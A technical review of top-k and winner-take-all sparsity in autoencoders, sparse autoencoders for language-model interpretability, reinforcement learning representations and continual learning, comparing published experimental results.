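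Selection has two stages. The first, called spatial sparsity, keeps the largest value in each feature map and sets the rest to zero. With 128 maps, each image then has 128 winners, one per filter. The second stage applies the per-unit k per cent rule to these winners. In a batch of 100 images, each filter has 100 winners, and the network keeps the largest k per cent of them. At k = 5, it keeps 640 of the batch's 12,800 winners, an average of 6.4 per image.

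The first stage can truncate as well. If an image contains two vertical edges of nearly equal strength, the filter for vertical edges can represent only one of them. When a reviewer asked why the limit was so strict, Makhzani and Frey replied that they had tried keeping several values per map, which lowered the reconstruction error but raised the classification error because the filters were less sharp. They gave no figures in their reply, but if the result holds, truncation in training can improve the dictionary even though it makes the reconstruction worse.

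Spatial sparsity alone makes every filter contribute to every image. The filters that Makhzani and Frey show from this kind of training are small local strokes. The second stage, lifetime sparsity, lets a filter specialise in a pattern that only some images contain. When a reviewer questioned the motivation for lifetime sparsity, Makhzani and Frey replied that it stops filters from dying or being used for every image, since both make a filter uninformative.

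They also found that the second stage can keep too few activations. With 64 filters trained on MNIST, keeping 20 per cent of the winners produced rare but useful features and better classification. At 5 per cent, the features were too rare and too diverse to divide a digit into parts. The same happened at 10 per cent with 64 filters trained on faces. This is probably because keeping 20 per cent leaves an average of about 13 filters to rebuild each digit, while keeping 5 per cent leaves about three. With so few filters, each one has to look like a large piece of a particular digit.

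Makhzani and Frey trained fully connected networks with 1,000 units on MNIST, keeping the largest 10, 5 or 2 per cent of each unit's activations across a batch. This left an average of 100, 50 or 20 active units per image. The features were too local at 10 per cent, formed longer and more useful strokes at 5 per cent, and were too global at 2 per cent. The k-sparse autoencoder, also with 1,000 units, had shown the same progression at k = 100, 40 and 10. These results suggest that the character of the filters depends mainly on the average number of active units per image, and much less on whether activations are selected within each image or for each unit across the batch.

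### Results on images

Makhzani and Frey tested the features by training a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, on top of the frozen network. The tests below used all the available labels.

| Features for MNIST | Classification error |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder with random deletions | 1.60% |
| k-sparse autoencoder | 1.35% |
| Winner-take-all, 2,000 units, k = 5 | 1.20% |
| Winner-take-all, two stacked networks, k = 5 and 2 | 1.11% |
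| Convolutional winner-take-all, 16 maps | 1.02% |
| Convolutional winner-take-all, 128 maps | 0.64% |
| Convolutional winner-take-all, stacked, 128 and 2,048 maps | 0.48% |

Makhzani and Frey stacked two networks by freezing the first and training the second on its output. The difference between 1.35 and 1.20 per cent is 15 images out of 10,000, which could be chance. Besides using a different selection rule, the winner-take-all network had twice as many units as the k-sparse one, and the classifier on top was a support vector machine instead of logistic regression. Makhzani and Frey attribute the better result to the larger networks they could train without dead units. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training networks of the same size with both rules.

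In the same paper, Makhzani and Frey test the rule more directly on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that learns a probability distribution over its inputs using binary hidden units. Adding the per-unit rule with k at 30 per cent reduced its error on MNIST from 1.60 to 1.38 per cent. They chose a much larger percentage than for the autoencoders because the binary units already restrict the network. The paper gives no such comparison for the autoencoders, where the case for the per-unit rule rests largely on pictures of the filters.

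The convolutional results are stronger. With 16 maps and the same decoder design, the error was 1.02 per cent, compared with 1.38 per cent for a deconvolutional network, an older method that runs a slow iterative search for each image. The best stacked network's error was 0.48 per cent, a little over half that of the best earlier sparse convolutional methods in the comparison. Two methods that did not rely on sparse coding had lower errors, at 0.39 and 0.43 per cent.

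CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is harder. The main comparison was with triangle k-means, which groups image patches into clusters and describes each new patch by its closeness to the cluster centres. With 64 maps, the winner-take-all autoencoder classified 68.9 per cent of the photographs correctly and triangle k-means 62.3 per cent. With 256 maps, the scores were 72.3 and 70.2 per cent, so the lead shrank from 6.6 points to 2.1. Makhzani and Frey attribute the lead to convolutional training, which avoids learning shifted copies of the same pattern. The result is therefore weak evidence for the selection rule.

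The largest stack, with 256, 1,024 and 4,096 maps, reached 80.1 per cent. A single layer of triangle k-means with 4,000 maps reached 79.6 per cent, and three other methods that learned their features without labels reached 82.0 to 82.9 per cent. Makhzani and Frey point out that those three methods each used something extra, such as averaging over seven models, heavy augmentation of the training images or a learned pattern of connections between layers. A network trained with labels throughout reached 88.3 per cent.

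Two reviewers asked whether training the whole network further with labels would help. Makhzani and Frey answered that when labels were plentiful, the fine-tuned network was only marginally better than a randomly initialised one, though it reached good accuracy faster. They thought the method's main advantage was in problems with few labels.

### Per-unit budgets in language-model SAEs

Ayonrinde brought selection along columns to SAEs in 2024 with the feature-choice SAE, in which each unit keeps its m largest activations across the tokens in a batch. The simplest version gives every unit the same m, as Makhzani and Frey did. Ayonrinde found that this works poorly on language, where some features are far more common than others. In SAEs released by Gao and colleagues, how often each unit activated closely followed Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in a text.

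The remedy is to give the i-th most common unit a budget proportional to 1/(i + β)^α. For SAEs on GPT-2 small, Ayonrinde estimated α at about 1.0 and β at about 6.8. The smallest SAEs in these experiments had 3,072 units, trained on batches of 1,536 tokens, and kept 0.8 per cent of all possible activations. An equal division would give every unit about 12 tokens per batch. The formula gives the most common unit about 800, the hundredth most common about 58 and the least common 2.

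Ayonrinde measured both versions by loss recovered, a score for how well the language model still predicts text from the SAE's reconstructions. The unequal budgets beat the equal ones by more than 10 percentage points. They also beat ordinary top-k at the same average L0. The number of active units varied from token to token. The start-of-text marker, which is easy to reconstruct because it is always the same, needed only about ten.

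Ayonrinde first trained the SAE with free selection over the whole batch, adding auxiliary losses for rarely used units, and then fine-tuned it with the fixed budgets and no auxiliary loss. The final SAEs had no dead units. Ayonrinde reports the same for SAEs with 16 and 34 million units, although the experiments described in detail stop at about 25,000. A rule that gives each unit a place in every batch makes it active almost by definition, so the absence of dead units doesn't show that all of them represent something. Ayonrinde notes that batches must be large enough for each feature to be expected every few batches. With batches of 1,536 tokens, a feature that occurs on one token in a million would appear in about one batch in 650.

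Common features are the bigger problem for an equal budget, and language models appear to have many of them. Gao and colleagues kept finding the same units among the most frequently active in their SAEs on GPT-2 small. One was active on about 40 per cent of tokens and responded more strongly to later tokens in the text. Another was active on about 35 per cent and responded more strongly to earlier ones. They suspected that per-input top-k was already cutting off the lower values of both. A budget of 5 per cent would delete seven-eighths of the first unit's activations and keep only the largest, so the unit would be active only on the latest tokens and would not distinguish the positions of the rest.

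Such units could be artefacts of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They took the units of an SAE that were active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, removed those units' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer frequently active units. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer units did not have this effect. The frequently active units therefore reflect something in the language model.

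Sun and colleagues could identify what some of these common units represented. Certain units tracked the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which a model needs at every token to predict, for instance, when a full stop is due. One pair tracked how uncertain the model was about the next token. Another unit, active on 16 per cent of tokens, mainly affected the model's tendency to produce tokens beginning with R. Many common units came in pairs with opposite directions. Gao and colleagues had also seen such pairs and guessed that they were a failure of training. Sun and colleagues argue instead that an SAE needs two units to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a unit's activation cannot be negative.

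This evidence counts against Makhzani and Frey's view that a unit used on every input is uninformative, at least for language models, but it does not show that every common unit is worth keeping. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that units in their SAEs tended to be harder to interpret the more often they were active. They tried a softer limit on how often each unit is active. The usual L0 penalty depends only on the average frequency of all the units, regardless of how evenly activity is spread among them. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each unit's frequency f, making the penalty for each unit roughly f + f²/f₀, for a chosen constant f₀. With f₀ at 0.1, the penalty is a tenth larger than before for a unit active on 1 per cent of tokens, and five times as large for one active on 40 per cent.

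In JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 units, trained on Gemma 2 9B, the new term eliminated most of the units that activated very often and barely changed how often the others did. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty but compared well with top-k. Interpretability, with each unit weighted by how often it activated, stayed the same or improved.

A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the team's post that describes this work, objected that common units might be the axes of a multidimensional feature. If so, splitting them into rarer units would raise the interpretability scores but take the SAE further from the features the model uses. Sun and colleagues' removal experiment makes this objection more plausible. Smith and colleagues were themselves unsure whether common units should be removed, and they could not rule out that the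 penalty had merely split each one into several rarer units that were just as hard to interpret.

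## Using more units at test time than in training

After training, Makhzani and Frey kept more than k activations when they passed codes from the k-sparse autoencoder to a classifier, and they turned off the sparsity constraint in their winner-take-all autoencoder. These choices are the earliest evidence that the discarded values can be useful, but the evidence is indirect because an activation that helps a classifier may not help the decoder.

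### The relaxed rules

With the k-sparse autoencoder, the classifier receives the αk largest activations, where α is at least 1. Makhzani and Frey chose α using validation images. They got their best results with k = 25 and α = 3 on MNIST (75 of 1,000 units active) and with k = 150 and α = 2 on NORB (300 of 4,000 units active). For the invented input x1, keeping four activations instead of two would restore the discarded 0.7 and 0.6.

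In the winner-take-all autoencoder, the classifier receives the full output of the ReLU encoder. Inputs x2 and x4, whose codes were empty under the per-unit k per cent rule, would get all their activations back. The convolutional version drops both of its selection stages, then takes the largest value in each small region (for example, 4 × 4 positions) of every feature map. When Makhzani and Frey stack two networks, the second one trains on these relaxed codes. The classification results therefore measure how good the filters are, not how well a classifier would do with the sparse codes used in training.

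The k-sparse autoencoder still needs some selection at test time, because selection is its only nonlinear step. If all 1,000 activations were kept, the code would be a linear function of the pixels, and a linear classifier could compute only what it could already compute from the pixels. Logistic regression had an error of 7.20 per cent on raw MNIST pixels, compared with 1.35 per cent on the 75 largest activations. Adding discarded values can therefore help only up to a point. The winner-take-all encoder doesn't have this problem, because its ReLU layers remain nonlinear without the selection step.

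### Hard and soft assignment

The idea of using more units at test time than in training came from work on image classification with clusters. In the codebook approach, a clustering algorithm finds a set of typical image patches, called codewords. The method then assigns each patch of a new image to the nearest codeword and describes the image by how many patches each codeword receives. This is called hard assignment, and it is equivalent to top-k with k = 1.

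In 2008, van Gemert, Geusebroek and colleagues, in *Kernel Codebooks for Scene Categorization*, distinguished two faults in it. A patch may lie almost as close to a second codeword, which gets nothing, or it may be far from every codeword and still cast a full vote. They corrected each fault separately, using a weight K that falls with the distance D between a patch r and a codeword w. To correct the first, they split the vote among all the codewords, so that each receives the share

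K(D(w, r)) / Σᵥ K(D(v, r)),

where the sum runs over every codeword v. To correct the second, they gave the whole vote to the nearest codeword but reduced it to K(D(w, r)). A third version gave every codeword its own weight K(D(w, r)) without making the weights add up to one, which corrects both faults.

They tested all the versions on 4,485 photographs of 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchens, forests and streets. Within each of ten random splits into training and test images, hard and soft assignment used the same codewords, so any difference came from the encoding. Splitting the vote worked best for every vocabulary size from 25 to 3,200 codewords, though not always by a significant margin. When patches were described by 128 numbers, splitting votes among 200 codewords worked better than hard assignment with 400. Reducing the votes of distant patches always gave the worst results. The third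 version beat hard assignment only with smaller vocabularies. In this experiment, restoring discarded runners-up helped, but weakening winners that fitted badly did not.

Makhzani and Frey cite this as evidence about k-means, the standard clustering algorithm, although van Gemert and colleagues used a different one that spreads codewords more evenly. A direct test with k-means came from Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*. Their hard version sets the nearest cluster's entry to 1 and all others to 0. Their "triangle" version computes the distance z_j from the patch to each cluster centre and sets

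f_j = max(0, μ − z_j),

where μ is the patch's average distance to all the centres. Clusters that are further away than average get zero, which is roughly half of them.

Both versions used 1,600 clusters learned from patches of 6 × 6 pixels. Coates and colleagues encoded the patch at every position in an image, added up the codes within each quarter of the image and trained a linear support vector machine on the sums. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 68.6 per cent with hard assignment and 77.9 per cent with the triangle version. An older kind of sparse autoencoder, which penalises average activation, reached 73.4 per cent. On NORB, the two versions were nearly equal, with 96.9 per cent for hard assignment and 97.0 per cent for the triangle version.

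The triangle version both keeps more entries and replaces ones and zeros with graded values. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, come closer to separating the effects of these two changes. They trained several dictionaries of 1,600 directions on CIFAR-10 patches and combined each with several encoders. One encoder was orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the direction that most reduces the remaining error and then refits all the values. Another computed the inner product with every direction, subtracted a fixed threshold and set negative results to zero. The table shows cross-validation classification accuracy with the best settings for each combination.

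| Dictionary | One direction kept | Up to ten kept | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with one active direction | 71.4% | 76.0% | 78.9% |
| Trained with up to ten | 70.7% | 75.3% | 79.4% |
| Random patches, no training | 70.1% | 71.6% | 78.1% |
| Random numbers, no training | 65.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The first row most clearly supports relaxing a constraint after training. With the same dictionary and graded kept values, allowing ten active directions instead of one adds 4.6 points. The gains are smaller with the two untrained dictionaries, at 1.5 and 2.8 points. Training with ten directions was no better than training with one and encoding with ten.

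### What a classifier can use

The 2013 paper doesn't establish that the k-sparse rule discards learned features that the classifier needs. Makhzani and Frey describe the results with αk units as only "slightly better", and they give no error rate for the same dictionary at α = 1. Validation selected α = 3 when α = 1 was also available, so the extra units probably helped a little, but the size of the gain is unknown. The winner-take-all paper likewise reports that a softer constraint classifies better, but gives no figures with the constraint left on.

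The extra activations in a k-sparse code may also improve classification just by giving the classifier more features to work with. Coates and colleagues point out that a large number of nonlinear functions of the data can make classes easier to separate with a linear classifier, however the functions were chosen. The random patches in the table fit this explanation. They were untrained, but with a fixed threshold they reached 78.1 per cent, within about a point of the trained dictionaries.

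The decoder is less flexible than a classifier, which learns a weight for each unit from labelled data and can set that weight near zero if the unit adds nothing. The decoder adds every active unit's direction, scaled by its activation. In the earlier example, an input of 1 part horizontal and 0.2 parts vertical had activations of 1 for the horizontal direction and about 0.85 for the diagonal. If the decoder uses the same directions and only the largest activation is kept, it outputs (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.04. Keeping the diagonal as well changes the output to (1.6, 0.6) and raises the error to 0.52. The error rises because the diagonal mostly duplicates what the horizontal unit already supplied, though a classifier could still use the diagonal unit's activation.

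Keeping more units active doesn't always help classifiers either. On Caltech 101, a collection of photographs of objects, Coates and Ng had only 30 labelled images per class. Their fixed threshold gave 67.7 per cent accuracy. Adjusting the threshold for each input so that exactly 20 entries were non-zero, which amounts to per-input top-k, raised accuracy to 70.1 per cent. A full sparse coding search with the same dictionary reached 72.6 per cent. On STL-10, which also has few labels, sparse coding reached 59.0 per cent and the fixed threshold 54.9 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the two were nearly equal when labels were plentiful. With few labels, a classifier has less chance to learn which activations to ignore.

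The convolutional winner-take-all autoencoder did well with few labels after its sparsity constraint was removed. With 300 labelled digits, Makhzani and Frey report an error of 3.47 per cent, compared with 4.15 and 4.70 per cent for two other methods designed to need few labels and 7.18 per cent for a network trained only on the labelled digits. They don't say whether keeping the constraint would have lowered the error further.

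### Running an SAE at a different k

SAEs offer a more direct test, because researchers can measure how the extra activations affect the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues trained top-k SAEs at one value of k and then ran them at another, k′, without further training. The reconstruction error fell steadily as k′ rose towards k, so the largest activations alone gave a usable approximation. The error kept falling for values slightly above k, then rose substantially at higher values, although the language model's predictions worsened less than the reconstruction did.

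The small improvement just above k is the best evidence here that the code is truncated. The decoder had never used the values just below the cutoff on those inputs, but adding them made the reconstruction more accurate. Gao and colleagues say that Makhzani and Frey described the same result in 2013, but the 2013 paper reports only that extra units improved classification. It gives no reconstruction error for different values of α.

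Gao and colleagues interpret the later rise in error as a kind of overfitting to k. This is plausible because training doesn't correct discarded activations. An activation can be much too large without adding to the loss, as long as k others are larger.

Their remedy, Multi-TopK, adds a second reconstruction to the training loss. With L(k) as the error when k activations are kept, the loss becomes, for example,

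L(k) + L(4k)/8.

An SAE intended for k = 32 would thus also learn to reconstruct its input from its 128 largest activations, with that second error counting for an eighth as much in the loss. This was enough to make the error fall as k′, the number of units used at test time, increased over its whole range. The error at k itself was slightly higher than with ordinary top-k training. Activations below the cutoff can therefore be useful to a decoder, but they become reliable only if training sometimes includes them.

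A more recent experiment supports this explanation. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) compared HierarchicalTopK, a single SAE trained across many values of k up to 128, with separate SAEs trained at 32, 64 and 128. For every number of active units up to 128, the single SAE reconstructed its input at least as well as the separate ones. The comparison also included BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active units, so its decoder is trained with varying numbers of them. BatchTopK's reconstructions kept improving between 128 and 512 active units.

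These experiments measure reconstruction, so they don't replicate the classification result of 2013. The closest modern counterpart is a test by Gao and colleagues that used 61 datasets labelled with known features, such as the sentiment or language of a text. For each dataset, they found the single unit whose value best predicted the label. They used the units' values before selection, which is in effect the winner-take-all practice of switching the selection rule off. The scores improved and then worsened as the training k increased. The test doesn't show how much label information the cutoff removes, because it has no scores computed after selection for comparison.

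### The dictionary stays as it was trained

Relaxing the rule at test time restores activations of existing units, but it can't add a feature that no unit has learned. It also doesn't show that training with more units would have been better. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* trained top-k SAEs at several values of k on artificial data with known features. Raising k from 4 to 13 cut the reconstruction loss from 0.0106 to 0.0003, but the share of true features with a closely matching dictionary direction fell from 100 to 11 per cent. In these tests, training with the smaller k gave a better dictionary even though it discarded more of the code.

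That result favours learning with few active units and encoding with more. On CIFAR-10, dictionaries trained with one active direction and with ten classified about equally well under every encoder, so those results are more neutral. Coates and Ng had 1,600 directions for patches with 108 dimensions, and they argue that with so many directions, almost any set that covers the data works. They expected training to matter more for smaller dictionaries. The k-sparse autoencoder for MNIST is much closer to that case, with 1,000 units for 784 pixels, and its filters changed visibly with k.

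## A test of both rules in reinforcement learning

An agent that learns while it acts meets its experience in sequence and learns partly from its own earlier estimates, whereas a classifier trained on frozen codes can go over the same examples many times in mixed order. Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2018), in *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, tested both selection rules with such agents and found neither effective. In their view, the rules "tend to truncate non-negligible values or produce insufficiently sparse representations". This explanation is less certain than the poor results themselves, because they did not measure the size of the discarded activations.

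### Why shared units matter to an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible. Many agents do this by estimating action-values. The action-value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. In the experiment, each estimate was a linear function of the state's code φ(s), with one set of weights per action:

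Q(s, a) = φ(s) · w_a.

The agents learned with a method called Sarsa(0), which updates the weights after every step. Suppose the agent receives reward r, arrives in state s′ and picks action a′ there. The error in its old estimate is

δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and the weights w_a change by αδφ(s), where α is the step size. The agent therefore uses its own estimate for the next state as part of the target, which is known as bootstrapping.

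The same update changes the value of action a in every other state u by αδ φ(s) · φ(u). This change is useful generalisation if the action should have similar values in both states, and interference if not. When the two states' codes share no active unit, the dot product is zero and updating one state doesn't change the other's values.

Selecting the largest activations does not always reduce interference. Suppose the four invented inputs x1 to x4 are states, and an update raises the value of an action in x1 by 1. The value of that action in the other states then changes by these amounts:

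| State | All activations kept | Per-input top-k, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x2 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| x3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| x4 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

With k = 2, x1 no longer affects x3, but its effect on x2 and x4 grows. The rule removes units C and D from x1's code, so the whole change must come from A and B, and A is also the strongest unit in x2 and x4. The codes of x1 and x4 now share one unit instead of two, yet they interfere more. Under the per-unit rule at 25 per cent, the codes for x2 and x4 were empty, which prevented interference with those states but also prevented an agent from learning their values.

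Interference also occurs when a network learns several tasks in turn, but it is thought to be especially harmful to a reinforcement learning agent, even on a single task. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) gives three reasons: successive observations are similar, the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, and its targets change because they contain its own estimates. Liu and colleagues stress the last reason. If an update wrongly lowers the estimated value of a distant state, the error enters the targets of the states leading to it and can spread from there.

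Giving each state a separate code would remove interference, but the agent would then have to learn each state from scratch, as if it kept a table with one entry per state. The agent needs a local code, in which nearby states share units and distant ones do not. Tile coding, an older method, produces such a code by laying several offset grids over the state space. Each state activates one cell in each grid, so every state has the same number of active units. A code can therefore be local with a fixed number of active units, provided the units are local by design.

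### Four control tasks

Liu and colleagues used four standard tasks. In Mountain Car, the agent drives an underpowered car up a hill by first rolling backwards to gain speed. In Puddle World, it crosses a square to reach one corner while avoiding puddles. In Acrobot, it swings a two-link robot upward, and in Catcher, it catches apples.

Their network had two hidden layers, with 32 and 256 units, and the second layer's activations formed the code. They trained the network to predict values from a large batch of recorded experience. In Puddle World, for example, the experience came from a policy that went north or east with equal probability. They then froze the network and let a Sarsa(0) agent learn only the final weights, to separate the quality of the code from the difficulty of training a whole network while acting.

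For per-input top-k, they tried k = 16, 32, 64 and 128, lowering k gradually on Makhzani and Frey's schedule. For the per-unit k per cent rule, they tried 6.25, 12.5, 25 and 50 per cent. With 256 units, these percentages give averages of 16, 32, 64 and 128 active units per state, so the two ranges match. They chose the settings with the best control performance across 10 runs, then averaged the final learning curves across 30.

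The plain network did poorly, improving and then getting worse in Mountain Car and learning nothing in Catcher. Tile coding worked well on all four tasks, and so did a network trained with Liu and colleagues' own sparsity penalty. A simpler penalty on the squared activations did about as well except in Catcher. Neither selection rule was effective across the tasks. Dropout, which deletes units at random during training, and penalties on the weights did not work consistently either, so preventing overfitting probably doesn't explain the success of the sparse networks.

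There is also evidence that bootstrapping played a part. Liu and colleagues tracked the estimated values of five widely spaced states in Puddle World while the agent learned. The estimates kept the right order and approached the true values with their own network, but tended to fall together with the plain network, as one would expect if an update in one place lowered values everywhere. This evidence is only suggestive, since it covers five states in one task. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides more systematic support. It defines a direct measure of interference and reports that this measure correlates with unstable control across a variety of networks.

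### How much the codes overlapped

The 2018 experiment measured the codes in two ways. Instance sparsity is the percentage of non-dead units active on one input, so a low figure means a sparse code. Activation overlap is the number of units active on both of two inputs. Liu and colleagues averaged the overlap over all pairs from four selected states in Mountain Car and five in Puddle World.

| Network | Mountain Car | Puddle World |
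|---|---|---|
| Plain | 106.5 | 54.0 |
| Per-input top-k | 36.6 | 61.8 |
| Winner-take-all (per-unit rule) | 24.8 | 6.5 |
| Penalty on squared activations | 30.0 | 3.8 |
| Penalty on absolute activations | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| Liu and colleagues' penalty | 16.8 | 8.8 |

Two codes with k active units each can share at most k of them. Both overlaps for top-k exceed 32, so the tuned k must have been 64 or 128 in both tasks, unless more units were active at test time than in training. In Puddle World, the overlap was 61.8. If k was 64, distant states had almost identical codes. If k was 128, the overlap was close to the 64 units that two random choices of 128 out of 256 would share. Either way, the code was not local, and it overlapped more than the plain network's. This supports the second half of the criticism, that the codes were not sparse enough.

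Truncation might explain why the tuning did not select k = 16 or k = 32. But small values of k can also leave more units dead or produce worse features, as happened with k = 10 on MNIST. Liu and colleagues write that their top-k networks were prone to dead units and often truncated non-negligible values, but they give no figures for either problem, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

The winner-take-all result is harder to explain. In Puddle World, the network's overlap of 6.5 lies between those of two networks that learned the task well. Truncation probably did not affect the agent directly either. An agent encodes one state at a time, so it has no batch in which to rank each unit's activations, and the rule was presumably off during control, as it was in Makhzani and Frey's own tests. Any harm from truncation would then have come from the features the network learned beforehand,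 when the code for each state depended on the other 63 states in the batch.

Low overlap does not guarantee good control. The penalty on absolute activations reduced the overlap in Puddle World to 0.4, but the network trained with it was effective only in Mountain Car, and only early in learning. Liu and colleagues note that both activation penalties pushed many units to respond only in a very small region, which leaves little basis for generalising. The overlap measure also counts shared units regardless of their strength, so the measured overlap between x1 and x4 would fall after selection even though they interfere more.

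The comparison has other limits as a test of the two rules. Most of the networks learned to predict values instead of reconstructing their input, so they were not autoencoders. Autoencoder versions of both rules did significantly worse, according to a footnote that again gives no figures. There were nine combinations of settings to choose from for the new penalty and four for each selection rule. The results also depended on the type of unit. The main ones are for ReLU units, but with sigmoid units, whose activations lie between 0 and 1, both rules did well in Puddle World, though not on all four tasks.

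### Sparsity without ranking

Liu and colleagues' alternative adapts the KL penalty of older sparse autoencoders to ReLU units. It treats each unit's activations as if they followed an exponential distribution, which has its highest density at zero and no upper limit. If β is the target average and β̂ is the unit's actual average over a batch, the divergence is

log β̂ + β/β̂ − log β − 1.

The penalty equals this expression when β̂ is greater than β, and zero otherwise. With a target β of 0.1, a unit that averages 0.2 has a penalty of log 2 + 0.5 − 1, or about 0.19, and a unit that averages 0.05 has none.

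Without the clipping, the second unit's penalty would be about 0.31, larger than the first's, and training would push its activations up. The unclipped version made the codes denser than the plain network's in several tasks. In Puddle World, for instance, it raised the overlap from 54.0 to 71.4. It also led to noticeably worse control than the clipped version. The clipped penalty applies only to units that are less sparse than the target, so a unit for a rare feature can stay inactive without being pushed to respond to something else.

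The penalty also lets the number of active units vary between states, because it applies to each unit's average activation. It doesn't remove an activation just because other units have larger ones. It only discourages activations in units whose average is above the target, and these can stay large if they reduce the prediction error enough.

However, the penalty does not guarantee that any activations will be zero. A ReLU network could satisfy the penalty by shrinking all of a unit's activations and enlarging the unit's outgoing weights to compensate, which would leave its predictions unchanged. The codes did become sparse in the experiments, partly because ReLU units reach zero easily. Adding per-input top-k to the clipped penalty did not improve on the penalty alone.

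*Fuzzy Tiling Activations* (Pan, Banman and White, 2019) obtains sparsity without a penalty or competition between units. Its activation function turns one number into a list with one number for each of a set of intervals, or bins. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into four bins of width 0.25, the value 0.3 falls in the second, so a strict version gives (0, 1, 0, 0). The network could not learn through that version because its slope is zero almost everywhere. The fuzzy version lets neighbouring bins respond partially, and with a fuzziness of 0.25 it gives (0.95, 1, 0.8, 0).

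For bins of width d and fuzziness η, at most 2⌊η/d⌋ + 3 entries are non-zero, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Pan and colleagues used 20 bins with η equal to d, so at most five of the 20 entries could be non-zero. Like top-k, this limits the number of active units. But each original number has its own bins, so a small number is not discarded because others are larger. The strict version loses only the number's exact position within its bin.

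Pan and colleagues tested the function in agents that learn the whole network while acting. Such agents often need a target network, an older copy of the network that supplies stable values for bootstrapping. On three of four simple control tasks, the new function clearly improved learning, and agents did better without the target network than with it. The fourth task, LunarLander, needed a narrower range of values. Control was poor both when the range was far too small, where overlap was low, and when it was too large, where overlap was high. Pan and colleagues suggest that too little overlap leaves the agent unable to generalise, which may also explain the problem with the penalty on absolute activations.

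### Competition that helped an agent

A positive result for winner-take-all predates Liu and colleagues' experiment. In *Learning sparse representations in reinforcement learning*, Rafati and Noelle (2019) extend work on Puddle World that they first reported in 2015. They let 10 per cent of the hidden units win for each state and trained the whole network with Sarsa. In Puddle World, with 220 hidden units, their agents reached the goal from 99.9 per cent of starting points, compared with 99.0 per cent for an otherwise identical network without competition. The gap is small but statistically significant over 20 simulations. The network with competition was also the only one to learn the best policy in Acrobot, and it learned the most stable policy in Mountain Car.

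Their rule is gentler than Makhzani and Frey's. It subtracts a value between the layer's k-th and (k+1)-th largest inputs, then passes the results through a sigmoid. Winners end up above 0.27 and losers below it, and a unit that narrowly loses has almost the same activation as one that narrowly wins. Losers also keep a gradient, so they can recover. By the end of training, the winners' activations were close to 1, so the network gradually arrived at a nearly all-or-nothing code.

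This fits Liu and colleagues' better results with sigmoid units in Puddle World, but the two experiments differed in several other ways. Rafati and Noelle trained their network while the agent acted and used up to 8,400 hidden units. They also encoded each coordinate as a bump of activity over 21 or more input units, which makes the input fairly local. Their results show that competition can help an agent, but not that strict top-k would have helped under the same conditions.

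### Top-k and forgetting

Researchers have also used top-k to protect networks against noise and to stop them from forgetting old tasks. The basic argument is that sparse codes rarely overlap much by chance when there are many units. Two random sets of k units out of n share k²/n units on average, so with k = 32 they share four units when n is 256 but only about 0.1 when n is 10,000. *How Can We Be So Dense?* (Ahmad and Scheinkman, 2019) shows that the probability of a large accidental match between sparse codes falls exponentially as n grows. The argument assumes that all codes are about equally likely, so top-k gives less protection when a few units win most of the time.

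They therefore favour units that have rarely won. Before ranking, they multiply each activation by exp(b(t − f)), where t is the target share of inputs, f is the share on which the unit has recently won and b sets the strength. With t = 0.1 and b = 1.5, the multiplier is 1.16 for a unit that has never won and 0.55 for one that wins on half of all inputs. Boosting spreads wins over more units, but it can keep an activation of 0.5 in the first unit and discard an activation of 1.0 in the second.

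Ahmad and Scheinkman's best sparse network still classified well, with an accuracy of 99.09 per cent on clean MNIST digits, compared with 99.31 per cent for their best dense network. Averaged over 11 noise levels, from none to half of the pixels corrupted, the sparse network classified about 94 per cent of images correctly and the dense one 88 per cent. Raising k by half at test time improved accuracy slightly, as Makhzani and Frey had found with their own relaxed rule.

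Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, tested forgetting more directly. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on one pair after another, without returning to earlier pairs. A network that could classify only the last pair would score 20 per cent on all ten classes. With 10,000 hidden units, an ordinary ReLU network scored 21 per cent and their modified top-k network, with k = 10, scored 71 per cent. Adding a method that protects important weights raised the top-k network's score to 86 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for a network trained on all classes at once.

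Top-k did poorly without the modifications. The table shows the results when Bricken and colleagues changed one component at a time in a smaller network of 1,000 units.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 63% |
| Cutoff not subtracted from the winners | 38% |
| No gradual lowering of k | 35% |
| Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 23% |
| Weights and inputs not scaled to length one | 20% |

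The second row is the most relevant to truncation. Makhzani and Frey leave the winners unchanged, whereas Bricken and colleagues subtract the largest losing activation from each winner, so a unit that barely wins has an activation close to zero. With k = 2, the code for x1 changes from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.1. The subtraction removes the jump at the cutoff but shrinks every surviving value, which would harm an autoencoder. It may help against forgetting because the update to a unit's outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, so a marginal winner's outgoing weights change little.

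The row for Adam suggests another possible reason for Liu and colleagues' poor results. Bricken and colleagues found that this optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients, goes on moving units after they stop winning and can kill many of them. The 2018 experiment used Adam for pre-training, so it could have contributed to the dead units, though nobody has tested this.

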